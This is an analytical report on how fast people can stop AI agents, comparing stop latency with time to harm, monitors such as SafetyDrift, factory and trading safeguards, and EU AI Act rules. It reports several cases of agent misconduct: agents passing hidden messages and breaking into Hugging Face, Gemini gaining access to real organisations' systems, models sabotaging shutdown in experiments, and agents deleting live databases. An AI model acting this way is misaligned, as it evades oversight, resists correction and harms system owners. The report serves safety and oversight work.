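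Suppose ten agents each take 12 actions a minute and a person needs ten seconds to issue the first stop. If one button stopped them all, the agents would complete 20 actions before stopping. If the person stopped them one at a time, five seconds apart, they would complete 65, including 45 after the first stop.

### With an alarm, without one, and away from the screen

The cases below assume one action every five seconds, or 12 a minute. That is slightly faster than the ten a minute calculated earlier for quick commands, but two sets of measurements support it. The median step in the logs of Zhu and colleagues took 4.9 seconds for the model and 0.1 seconds for the tools. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a median of 4.23 seconds for 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and 0.97 seconds for 30 calls to public web addresses that stood in for tools, which add up to 5.2 seconds.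 Three open models in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* were slower, at six to seven steps a minute.

All the cases also assume that the stop button works within a second and that no long command is running. The human times are as follows:

- **Watching, with an alarm.** The alarm sounds one step after the error, at five seconds (assumed). The person stops the agent first and reads later, which takes three seconds, the middle of the two-to-four-second guess drawn from driving studies.
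- **Watching, without an alarm.** The person notices after 30 seconds (assumed). This is slower than for a glaring error but much faster than reading every line in order. They then scroll back over six actions at two seconds each and take three more seconds to press stop, which makes 15 (assumed).
- **Away.** The logs of Zhu and colleagues show how long developers took to send their next message once the agent had finished. The median gap was 1.4 minutes, and one gap in ten lasted 20.6 minutes or more. The table uses both as notice times and keeps the 15-second response.

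| Case | Notice time | Response time | Take-effect time | Stop latency | Actions at 12 a minute | Actions at 2.5 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, alarm | 5 s | 3 s | 1 s | 9 s | 2 | under 1 |
| Watching, no alarm | 30 s | 15 s | 1 s | 46 s | 9 | 2 |
| Away, median gap | 84 s | 15 s | 1 s | 100 s | 20 | 4 |
| Away, one gap in ten | 1,236 s | 15 s | 1 s | 1,252 s | 250 | 52 |

The gaps are only a stand-in for how long people leave a working agent, because the agent had already finished and the gaps include the time people spent reading its answer and typing a reply.

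The last column uses the average rate over whole requests, which a few very long commands pull down. The median step took about five seconds, but the mean was 28 seconds. When a stop takes a few seconds to take effect, the 12-a-minute column is the better guide, because the steps right after an error are likely to be quick. Over 20 minutes, an agent will probably run into several long waits, so the 2.5-a-minute column is more accurate.

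A long wait can also help the person stopping the agent. If an agent makes a wrong edit and then runs tests for three minutes, it has done little more when someone stops it 46 seconds later. But people can't count on such a pause, because the tools took ten seconds or more in only one step in ten, and more than three minutes in one in a hundred.

Many runs would end before a person who is away comes back, and the overrun is then everything the agent did after the error. Few requests reach even a hundred tool calls, so an overrun of 250 would need an exceptionally long run.

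Reading back through a long list of actions before pressing stop gives the agent time to complete many more. If the person takes two seconds to read each action, the agent completes 0.4 new actions for every one read. Someone who comes back to 250 unread actions and reads them all before pressing stop lets the agent complete about 100 more.

### Why the average misleads

The table gives a single number for each latency, but the same person's latency varies from day to day. Suppose stop latency follows the log-normal distribution used earlier for drivers, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. This distribution fits human response times fairly well, and engineers also use it to model how long nuclear plant operators take to diagnose a fault.

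The distribution has two parameters, the median $m$ and the spread $\sigma$ (sigma), which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time. The mean is $m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and the 95th percentile is $m\,e^{1.645\sigma}$. With a median of 10 seconds and a sigma of 1, the mean is 16.5 seconds and the 95th percentile is about 52 seconds. An agent that takes one action every five seconds completes 2 actions in the median time, 3.3 in the mean time and about 10 in the 95th percentile time.

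An agent typically completes two actions before a stop takes effect, but in one stop out of 20 it completes ten or more. About 69% of stops are faster than the mean. The slowest tenth of stops account for 39% of all the actions in the overrun, so a team that wants to reduce the total should start with its slowest responses.

Nobody has measured sigma for people stopping agents, but other data give some idea of its size. The drivers described earlier who were reading when their car asked them to take over had a sigma of about 0.47, calculated from their mean and standard deviation. The gaps before developers' next messages had a sigma of about 2.1, estimated from the median and the 90th percentile. The table shows how latencies with a ten-second median would be distributed under each value.

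| Sigma | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (drivers who were reading) | 10 s, 2 actions | 11 s, 2 actions | 22 s, 4 actions |
| 1 (illustration) | 10 s, 2 actions | 16.5 s, 3.3 actions | 52 s, 10 actions |
| 2.1 (developers' gaps) | 10 s, 2 actions | 91 s, 18 actions | 316 s, 63 actions |

A test that reported only the median would make these three groups look equally safe. The real gaps were even more uneven than a log-normal curve with a sigma of 2.1 predicts. Their mean was 46.7 minutes, 33 times the median, because some developers left a session open overnight or for days.

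### One person supervising many agents

A person who checks ten agents in turn, for a minute each, returns to each agent every ten minutes. If they spot every error as soon as they look, an error goes unnoticed for about five minutes on average. An agent taking 12 actions a minute completes 60 actions in that time.

Researchers in robotics have worked on a similar problem since the early 2000s, usually to find out how many robots one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define the neglect time of a robot as how long a user can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The interaction effort is, roughly, the time the user then needs to get it going again. The number of robots that one person can run at once, the fan-out, is

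$$FO = \frac{NT}{IE} + 1$$

where $NT$ is the neglect time and $IE$ the interaction effort. A robot that can run for nine minutes alone and needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of ten, the same arrangement as the ten agents above.

The formula suits robots that fail harmlessly. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate it with a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Neglecting it wastes time but does no damage. An agent deleting files in the wrong folder keeps deleting them, so its neglect time must not exceed the time it takes to do harm, however well it usually works. If an error becomes permanent after two minutes and each check takes one minute, the fan-out is three agents. A person running ten would get back to the faulty one within two minutes only about one time in five.

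In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured neglect time on its own by putting simulated robots at random places and timing how long each kept making progress. The results were too high, because in practice users stepped in much sooner when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot to sort out small problems. Olsen and Wood also split the time a person spends on a robot into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Giving the command was a minor part, and choosing between robots takes longer as their number grows. The same is probably true of agents, since pressing stop takes a second but picking the right window out of ten may take longer.

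The largest delay may be failing to notice that anything needs attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. After selecting a drone in trouble, operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to send it a solution. When two drones needed help at once, the one left waiting was delayed by an average of 35 seconds. When the operator did not realise a drone needed help, the average delay was 263.7 seconds.

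At 12 actions a minute, 263.7 seconds is 53 actions, close to the 60 from the ten-agent calculation. The 263.7-second delay is one of the few measurements of how long people overlook a problem in several machines they supervise, but it comes from a small experiment on a very different task. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, and the problems included drones that circled because the operator had forgotten to give an order. The delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds, which would correspond to a sigma of about 0.8 in a log-normal distribution.

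Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the waiting time $WT$ to the formula:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IE + WT} + 1$$

If a drone can be left alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of interaction, adding two minutes of waiting lowers the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, from ten to four. In the study's data, accounting for waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones by 36% to 67%. Even when the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, the drop was 36%.

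With alarms, a person no longer has to check every agent to find the one in trouble. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) studied robots that learn handling tasks and sometimes need a person to step in. It estimates, from measurements on a single robot, that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If the alerts came at random, roughly the same share of them, up to nearly one in three, would arrive while the operator was busy with another robot. Under the paper's proposal, a robot that needs help pauses until the operator is free. An agent that kept working while its alarm waited would complete more actions before the operator could stop it.

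### Comparing stop latency with time to harm

Ten wrong edits to a backed-up project take a few minutes to fix, but one wrong email to a customer may be impossible to take back. The probability that the stop latency $S$ exceeds the time to harm $H$ is therefore more useful than the overrun. Safety engineers make the same comparison elsewhere. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) funded work on estimating the probability that an operator needs more time for a task than is available before something bad happens.

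For a log-normal latency with median $m$ and a known time to harm,

$$P(S > H) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln (H/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The table applies this to three of the earlier cases, taking their latencies as medians and assuming a sigma of 1.

| Case (median latency) | Harm after 10 s | Harm after 1 min | Harm after 5 min |
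|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, alarm (9 s) | 46% too late | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Watching, no alarm (46 s) | 94% | 40% | 3% |
| Away, median gap (100 s) | 99% | 70% | 14% |

An alarm makes the most difference when the time to harm is about 20 seconds, where it cuts the chance of a late stop from 80% to 21%. With a minute available, it cuts the chance from 40% to 3%, and with five minutes a person is usually in time even without one. The figures for the person who is away are optimistic, since the gaps in the developers' logs were more spread out than the figures assume. With a sigma of 2.1, the chance of a late stop when harm comes at five minutes is about 30% instead of 14%.

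Usually the time to harm is uncertain too. If it is also log-normal and independent of the latency, the two spreads combine:

$$P(S > H) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln (m_S/m_H)}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_H^2}}\right)$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_H$ are the medians of stop latency and time to harm, and $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_H$ are their spreads. If the median latency is ten seconds, $\sigma_S$ is 1 and harm occurs after exactly one minute, the stop comes too late in about 4% of cases. If one minute is only the median time to harm, with the same spread, the figure rises to about 10%. Comparing the averages would hide this, because the mean latency is 16.5 seconds, well under a minute.

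These formulas assume that the person always notices the error. Let $d$ be the share of errors that the person notices while there is still something to stop. The probability of a late stop is then $(1-d) + d\,P(S>H)$. Suppose a person watching an agent without an alarm notices 39% of errors, the share of silent defects that the programmers in the earlier experiment fixed. The stop would then come too late for a harm at five minutes 62% of the time, instead of 3%. Nearly all of that risk comes from errors the person misses, so pressing the button sooner would barely reduce it.

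When the time to harm is unknown, the number of actions in an overrun can give a rough estimate of the risk. If each action independently had the 0.8% chance of being irreversible that Anthropic's figures suggest, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be 1.6% for an overrun of two actions, 7% for nine and 15% for 20. Independence is doubtful, since an agent that is deleting the wrong folder is likely to delete something else next. Many irreversible actions also do no harm.

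In the worst case, the first wrong action does all the damage. A single request deleted PocketOS's database and nobody could take it back, so the time to harm was practically zero and the probability of a late stop was 100%, however fast the person reacted. The overrun formula would have given an unremarkable figure for that agent.

### A warning 3.7 steps ahead

An alarm that sounds before the harm gives a person more time to stop the agent. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor for cases where each step looks harmless but the sequence does not, such as when an agent reads confidential customer records, writes a summary and emails it outside the company.

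After each step, the monitor updates three facts about the agent: the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules use these facts to assign one of five risk levels: "safe", "mild", "elevated", "critical" or "violated". An agent that has read sensitive data and then makes an irreversible network request, such as sending an email, is rated "violated" and stays at that level because the request can't be undone.

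From 285 recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how often agents move from each level to each other level in one step. These probabilities form a matrix $\mathbf{P}$, and the chance that an agent at level $i$ reaches a violation within $h$ steps is the matching entry of $\mathbf{P}^h$. At the mild level, 13% of next steps led straight to a violation, and the chance of one within five steps was 46%. In communication tasks, the five-step chance from the mild level was 85%, but in system administration and debugging it was under 5% from any level. The monitor therefore uses a separate matrix for each type of task and raises an alarm when the probability of a violation passes a threshold.

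On 72 held-out test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised a false alarm in 11.8% of the safe runs. Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, mostly between two and seven. At five seconds a step, 3.7 steps is 18.5 seconds.

The person has to respond and the stop has to take effect within that time. If the two together take a median of ten seconds, with a sigma of 1, the stop comes too late in about 27% of cases. With a warning of only two steps, it comes too late half the time. An agent that takes six steps a minute would give 37 seconds of warning on average and cut failures to about 10%. Someone who is away from the screen would usually miss the window. Dhodapkar and Pishori mention that the monitor could instead pause the agent until a person approves, so the person's speed would no longer matter.

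The detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because the type of task predicts most of the violations by itself. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only six of the other 157. An alarm on every communication and data-handling run would have caught 97% of the violations, with false alarms in 12% of the safe runs. The monitor's main contribution is to show when in the run a violation is near.

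Dhodapkar and Pishori also ran everything in a simulated environment, and their rules detect violations by which tool the agent used, not by what it sent. An email could therefore count as a violation even if the agent had removed all personal details from it, so some alarms counted as correct may have been false. If people learn that many alarms are groundless, they will check before they stop the agent. Reading six actions, at two seconds each, would take 12 of the 18.5 seconds.

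## When does a human stop protect against harm?

A human stop prevents harm only if the stop latency is shorter than the time to harm. Nobody can stop a single irreversible action in time, and people are often too late when an agent does its damage within a minute. When harm builds up over days, a delay of a few seconds hardly matters, and even a late stop limits the damage. Engineers who work with fast systems in other fields mostly make the system halt by itself or restrict in advance what it can do, rather than rely on a person's reaction. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to build in a way to stop them, but it doesn't limit how long the stop may take to work.

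### Which errors a person can stop in time

The earlier formulas gave the probability that a stop comes too late, but simply comparing the time to harm with the time to stop is enough to show which of an agent's errors a person can stop before they cause harm. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes this comparison as a test of human oversight, using the shortest observed time to harm and the alert and stop latency under a realistic workload. An average time to harm would hide the errors that cause harm immediately.

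The request that deleted PocketOS's database caused harm almost instantly, so the only useful protections were an approval beforehand or a way to undo the deletion afterwards. Railway later added an undo that raised the time to harm from practically zero to 48 hours, without anyone having to react faster.

A stop can prevent some of the damage when the damage consists of many small effects. The deletion of 48,000 files in September took 103 seconds. The table shows how much a stop would have saved at three of the latencies calculated earlier, assuming that the script deleted files at a steady rate and that the stop ended the script.

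| Stop takes effect after | Live files deleted | Share of live files saved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 s (watching, alarm) | 4,200 | 91% |
| 46 s (watching, no alarm) | 21,500 | 55% |
| 100 s (away, median gap) | 46,800 | 3% |

Whether any of these stops came in time depends on how much the owner could lose without serious harm. If the developer could have rebuilt 1,000 files without much trouble, the time to harm was about two seconds, and even the person with an alarm was too late. If he could have rebuilt 25,000, the time to harm was 53 seconds, and a person watching without an alarm would typically have stopped the agent in time.

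Other errors build up gradually. Perez describes agents that drift, taking a series of small, seemingly sensible steps until they do something they shouldn't. Drift can be quick, as in the simulated runs where a monitor gave 3.7 steps of warning, but it can also last for weeks. In those longer cases a person has plenty of time to stop the agent, and the danger is that nobody does.

OpenAI's agents gave many warning signs before they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to Raftari, they had been misusing Artifactory, an internal service that stores software packages, since May. Agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another there, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June, monitoring detected agents scanning the network for open entry points,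 but the test continued. After an outage, staff removed the compromised software and revoked its passwords. Cyber tests then resumed before anyone had connected the warning signs.

OpenAI had about six weeks between a visible breach and the harm to another company, much longer than a person needs to press a stop button. Almost all of the delay before the stop was response time. Hugging Face's stop also came late, after the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, but it limited the damage by ending the intrusion.

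### How factories and markets allow for human delay

A worker who walks towards a moving robot may reach it before it can stop. Safety engineers don't ask anyone to react to this. A laser scanner or camera detects the worker and triggers the stop, and the engineers set the edge of its detection zone far enough out for the robot to halt first. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the international standard ISO 13855, defines this separation distance as the minimum that keeps a person from reaching the hazard before the dangerous movement ends. For someone who walks straight at the detection zone and may reach through it, the formula is

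$$S = K\,T + D + Z$$

Here $S$ is the separation distance and $K$ is the person's approach speed. $T$ is the time from when the sensor triggers until the machine is safe. $D$ is how far an arm can reach into the zone before the sensor registers it, and $Z$ is an allowance for the sensor's inaccuracy.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guidance sheet from the German statutory accident insurers, gives the example of a robot with a camera above it. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and a person walking at 1,600 mm a second covers 480 mm in that time. The camera can detect an object 55 mm wide, so it can register an upper arm, but by then the forearm and hand could already be 388 mm inside the zone. Another 105 mm allows for measurement errors and for how far the body must enter the zone before the camera reliably detects it. The required distance is therefore 973 mm. If the camera can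 only detect objects of 70 mm or more, an entire outstretched arm could go unnoticed, and the distance rises to 1,450 mm.

Suppose the robot instead stopped only after a colleague saw the danger and pressed a button, and that this added three seconds. By the same formula, the separation distance would grow by 4.8 metres, from just under one metre to almost six. If a factory doesn't have room for the calculated distance, ISO requires a change to the safeguard or the machine. The standard also fixes the walking speed, so an engineer can't shorten the distance by assuming that people will approach slowly.

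For an agent, delay serves the same purpose as distance. For example, a program could hold every deletion for a while before carrying it out. If a person watching without an alarm has a median latency of 46 seconds and a sigma of 1, as assumed earlier, a 46-second delay would give them time to stop half of the wrong deletions they notice. Stopping 95% of those would take a delay of about four minutes. Errors the person never notices would still go through.

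Trading firms can't hold back their orders for minutes, so European rules combine a human stop with automatic ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires algorithmic trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and trader sent each order, something Knight Capital's staff could not do quickly in 2012.

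RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of an event. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", but the regulation gives no figure for this. Five seconds is a short time for a person to learn of a problem, but an algorithm trading at Knight's rate of about 1,500 trades a second could complete about 7,500 trades in that time, and cancelling unexecuted orders would not reverse any of them.

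The most important parts of the same regulation are therefore the limits that work without a person. Firms must block orders that are too large or too far from a set price range, and must cap the number of messages they send. A counter must also disable the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, and the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. It places no orders while that employee decides when to restart it.

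On 6 May 2010, during the "flash crash" in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an automatic safeguard paused trading in E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 share index, faster than any person could have. The price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, which triggered a five-second pause, according to US Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), then the executive chairman of the exchange operator CME Group.

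After the pause, selling pressure eased, more buyers came in and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official findings. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change and cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' account fits its explanation. The pause therefore helped, even though the program behind the large sale that the regulators blamed kept selling into a rising market for more than five minutes afterwards.

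An agent's program could similarly pause when the number of deletions or outgoing messages jumps, whatever the reason. Five seconds was enough in a market full of trading programs ready to place orders, but it would rarely be enough for a person reading a log, so the agent would have to stay paused until somebody answered.

### Pilots who were expected to react in time

Aircraft designers sometimes count on a prompt human response. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and deal with an unintended activation in time. MCAS activated wrongly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and everyone on board died.

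*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, examined why the crews did not respond as the assessment had assumed. Aerospace America quotes its finding that the combination of alerts did not lead the pilots to carry out the right procedure immediately. The faulty activation came with other warnings because the speed and altitude readings were also unreliable. The Ethiopian crew would also have heard a loud recorded voice saying "Don't sink". HeraldNet reported that Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, called this "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator".

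The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft. It asked for tests of how all the alerts that might sound together affect pilots' recognition and response, and for better ways to check assumptions about pilot response in future designs. It also criticised the FAA's guidance for letting manufacturers assume a pilot response without clearly explaining how to account for several alerts at once.

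The stop latencies calculated earlier for people using AI agents also assume that one alarm sounds and the person knows what it means. Someone running ten agents may get a failed test, a request for approval and a security warning at the same moment. The pilots were trained, in their seats and at risk of dying, and they still didn't respond as the designers expected. A three-second response to an agent's alarm is therefore a poor basis for deciding what the agent may do unsupervised.

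### Authority, evidence and controls outside the model

People who have enough time to stop a system may still be unable to do so. Perez argues that stopping is a legal and institutional practice as much as a technical one. Someone must have the technical means to interrupt the system and the authority to use them. There must also be rules on what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

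He illustrates this with a dispute over two of Anthropic's models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had the technical means to do this, but it and the government disagreed about whether the government's evidence justified the order and who should make the final decision on the models' safety. Anthropic trained a new safeguard, and the public model returned worldwide on 1 July. The case concerned a whole service rather than an agent in the middle of a task, but an employee who sees a colleague's agent going wrong can also be unsure whether they are allowed to stop it.

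A stop must also work without the model's cooperation. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97% of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take priority. The situations were artificial, and Perez warns that they show resistance is possible but not how often it happens. He concludes that because an agent acts only through ordinary software, people can halt it by revoking its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connections, whatever the model writes.

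Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more doubtful in *Regulating AI Agents*. A kill switch that triggers on certain events works only if its designers can specify those events in advance, and agents often face situations nobody foresaw. Returning a system to an earlier state (rollback) requires a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist after an agent takes an irreversible action. They also doubt that people can follow agents working at superhuman speed and in large numbers, and point out that close oversight removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

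The objection to kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones, which act quickly but cover only the errors their designers anticipated. A person can recognise an unforeseen error, such as an agent renaming itself after a colleague, but needs time to do so. Automatic limits therefore suit errors that do their damage in seconds, such as mass deletions, while human judgement suits slow drift. Errors that are both fast and unforeseen remain a problem for both.

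### Deciding before the agent starts

Since people are slow to stop an agent but can think carefully beforehand, some researchers would have them decide in advance what it may do. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes an "action envelope" for AI systems that write, defend and test software. An accountable person defines which actions the system may take at its own speed, limited to those the organisation can reverse quickly enough. The system carries them out immediately, and people check a sample afterwards. Any other action waits for approval, or is unavailable if it can't wait.

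For each kind of action, Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, asking for approval is pointless, and the organisation must either allow the action within limits or not automate it. For example, a defensive system may block a suspicious internet address without approval if the block expires automatically, but it needs approval to cut off a production machine if nobody has tested how to restore the machine. Ghanem also requires a tested way to halt the system before the consequences occur, with drills to record how long the halt takes. His paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

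A 2025 incident shows why the limit has to be in the software. Ghanem writes that a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The user recovered the data from a snapshot. In response, the company that ran the platform separated test data from live data, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

Raftari expresses such a limit as a product of conditions:

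$$\text{Allow}(a) = \mathbf{1}[a \in \mathcal{A}]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{resource}(a) \in \mathcal{W}]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{risk}(a) < \tau]\;\mathbf{1}[q = \text{valid}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. The action $a$ must belong to the permitted set $\mathcal{A}$ and touch only resources on the approved list $\mathcal{W}$. Its estimated risk must be below a threshold $\tau$, and the authorisation $q$ must still be valid. A single zero makes the product zero and blocks the action without anyone having to notice a problem. At PocketOS, the storage volume with the live database would not have been on the approved list for a job in a test environment.

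The September deletion would have been harder to prevent. A rule allowing the agent to delete only the test copy would have protected the developer's working files only if it checked where each pointer in the copy led. A cap on the number of deletions is cruder but doesn't require anyone to foresee the pointers. The test copy held 7,332 files that the agent was supposed to delete, so a developer who knew its rough size could have set a cap of 10,000. The script would have reached that cap after about 19 seconds. If it worked through the test files and working files evenly, it would have deleted about 8,700 working files by then. That is a serious loss, but it is less than a fifth of the actual one and much less than a person watching without an alarm would typically have allowed.

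Limits set in advance can also weaken over time. If a cap interrupts legitimate work every day, people will raise it until it no longer restrains anything. Ghanem treats each widening of an envelope as a decision that someone must make and sign for, which at least records who removed the protection.

### The cost of stopping too readily

Stopping an agent at every odd-looking line is not the best policy, because a stop can leave files half changed and waste the work the agent has done. The person must also read up on where the agent was before restarting it. Many of these stops would be unnecessary, because agents often correct their own errors, as Duan and colleagues found.

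A simple calculation shows when an early stop is worthwhile. Let $C$ be the cost of an unnecessary stop, $B$ the loss that a necessary stop prevents, and $p$ the probability that the stop is necessary, meaning that the agent has made an error and will not correct it in time. Stopping is the better choice if

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Suppose an unnecessary stop wastes five minutes of work. If the error would take two hours to repair, the person should stop the agent whenever the chance that the stop is necessary exceeds 4%. If the repair would take only ten minutes, the threshold is 33%. If an odd line points to a real error 60% of the time, and the agent corrects half of its own errors, the stop is necessary 30% of the time. The person should then let the agent continue when the repair would take ten minutes and stop it when the repair would take two hours. These figures are invented, but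 they show why one rule for all tasks would be wrong.

The threshold is lower when a stop wastes less time. If the person can pause the agent, check what it is doing and let it continue with only half a minute lost, the threshold for the ten-minute repair falls from 33% to 5%. A pause that keeps the agent's work intact therefore makes it reasonable to act on weak suspicion, although it can still leave a running command half finished.

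An agent that stops itself may do so too late to prevent harm. In May 2026 Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests that were supposed to be closed off from the internet. Raftari notes that, according to Google, the model stopped itself in all three cases, but only after gaining access. In one case it had guessed a password. Stopping after entering someone else's system limits what an agent does next but doesn't make the access authorised.

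Stops that are easy to trigger can also cause harm. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeys anyone's stop command is open to sabotage, so a stop needs some check on who is giving the order. The check should happen in advance, for instance by limiting the stop command to logged-in users, because a password prompt in an emergency would add to the response time.

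Frequent false alarms also weaken the safeguard. DGUV reports that some workers in its studies kept their distance from a robot's detection zone, but others took the shortest route and accepted setting off the sensor if it didn't slow production much. It warns that a badly placed zone gives workers a reason to bypass the system. It recommends fitting the zone closely to the dangerous area and adding a warning zone so that people can turn back before they cause a stop. For the same reason, Raftari wants organisations to set the thresholds for automatic stops before a test begins, and to check how often the stops interrupt harmless work and how often they miss a real problem.

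### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Under paragraph 4(e), providers must enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state".

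This duty does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay on 29 June. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education, employment and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of products already under EU safety law, such as machinery.

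Even then, the rule won't cover many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk ones. A general coding assistant that deletes a developer's files, or an assistant that empties someone's inbox, would normally fall outside the listed areas. The Act therefore probably wouldn't have required a stop button in most of the deletions described earlier, though most of the products involved had one anyway.

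For the systems it covers, the Act doesn't set how soon an overseer must be able to notice a problem, or how many seconds may pass between the press of the stop button and the halt. It also doesn't define a safe state for a system that has sent half of a batch of payments. A button that takes a minute to work could comply with the wording of paragraph 4(e), unless a court or regulator decided that it was not effective oversight. Other rules do set times. A driver normally has ten seconds before an automated car starts to stop by itself, and RTS 6 allows five seconds for an alert.

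The Act also divides responsibility in a way that may leave the button unused. Providers must build the means of oversight and explain them. Organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses certain risks. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to put the providers' oversight measures into practice, and Perez adds that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. The Act is still more demanding than most rules. Only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez examined in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements on stopping.

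Technical standards could supply the missing number. European standards bodies are drafting them to turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements, and their delay was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Gardhouse and colleagues are not optimistic that the standards will be precise, since the one on accuracy describes ways to measure it but sets no minimum. A standard on stopping could follow ISO 13855, which requires each manufacturer to know its machines' stopping times and design around them, rather than setting one time for all machines.

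## How can stop latency be measured?

To measure stop latency, a team needs three timestamps for each error: when the agent took its first wrong action, when a person gave the stop command, and when the agent's last effect occurred. Agents' logs usually include the stop command, but they don't mark which actions were wrong and often omit effects that continue after the stop. The best method is therefore to plant errors deliberately, so that the team knows when each one began, and to include the errors nobody stops in the results. Timing only the stops in the logs can make people look several times faster than they are.

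### Six times to record

Three further times show where the delay arose.

| Time | What happens | Do ordinary logs contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error onset | The agent takes its first wrong action | They contain the action, but not that it was wrong |
| First visible sign | Evidence of the error appears on the person's screen | Rarely; they hold the text but not what was on the screen |
| Alarm | A monitor alerts the person | Yes, if there is a monitor |
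| Stop command | The person presses stop or types an order to stop | Yes, though a typed order looks like any other message |
| Last action | The agent takes its last action | Yes, unless a sub-agent keeps a separate log |
| Last effect | The last change occurs outside the agent | Only in the records of the system that changed |

The time of the last effect has to come from the file system, database or mail server that the agent was changing. In 17 of the 42 failed interventions that Wang and colleagues counted, mostly with more autonomous systems, users could not prevent further actions or effects. In the other 25, the agent continued its mistake or made it worse after the user objected. A latency measured only up to the stop command would be far too short in all 42 cases.

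All six times should be recorded on the same clock, because two computers' clocks can differ by more than the delay being measured. *Agentic RDZ* (2026), a test of an AI agent that detects radio interference and acts to end it, is a good example. One computer timed detection, decision, action and a final check in ten trials, and the check used a separate measurement instead of the agent's report. The medians of the four stages added up to 73.74 seconds. It is better to time the whole interval in every trial than to add medians, because when a few trials take very long, the sum of the medians is usually shorter than the median of the totals.

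Logs don't record the moment when a person notices an error, and sensors don't reveal it reliably either. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded programmers' screens, keystrokes, eye movements and heart activity, but the eye and heart data did not reliably separate those who fixed a silent defect from those who missed it. Those who fixed it spent more of the task without typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. A team can use the first sign of checking, such as scrolling back, as a rough marker of when the person noticed, or report notice time and response time as one figure.

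### Marking where an error began

In real work nobody knows the error onset in advance, so someone has to find it afterwards. Duan and colleagues did this for ReInBench, the dataset they used to study self-correction. It contains 1,259 runs, 986 on desktop tasks such as editing spreadsheets and 273 on websites.

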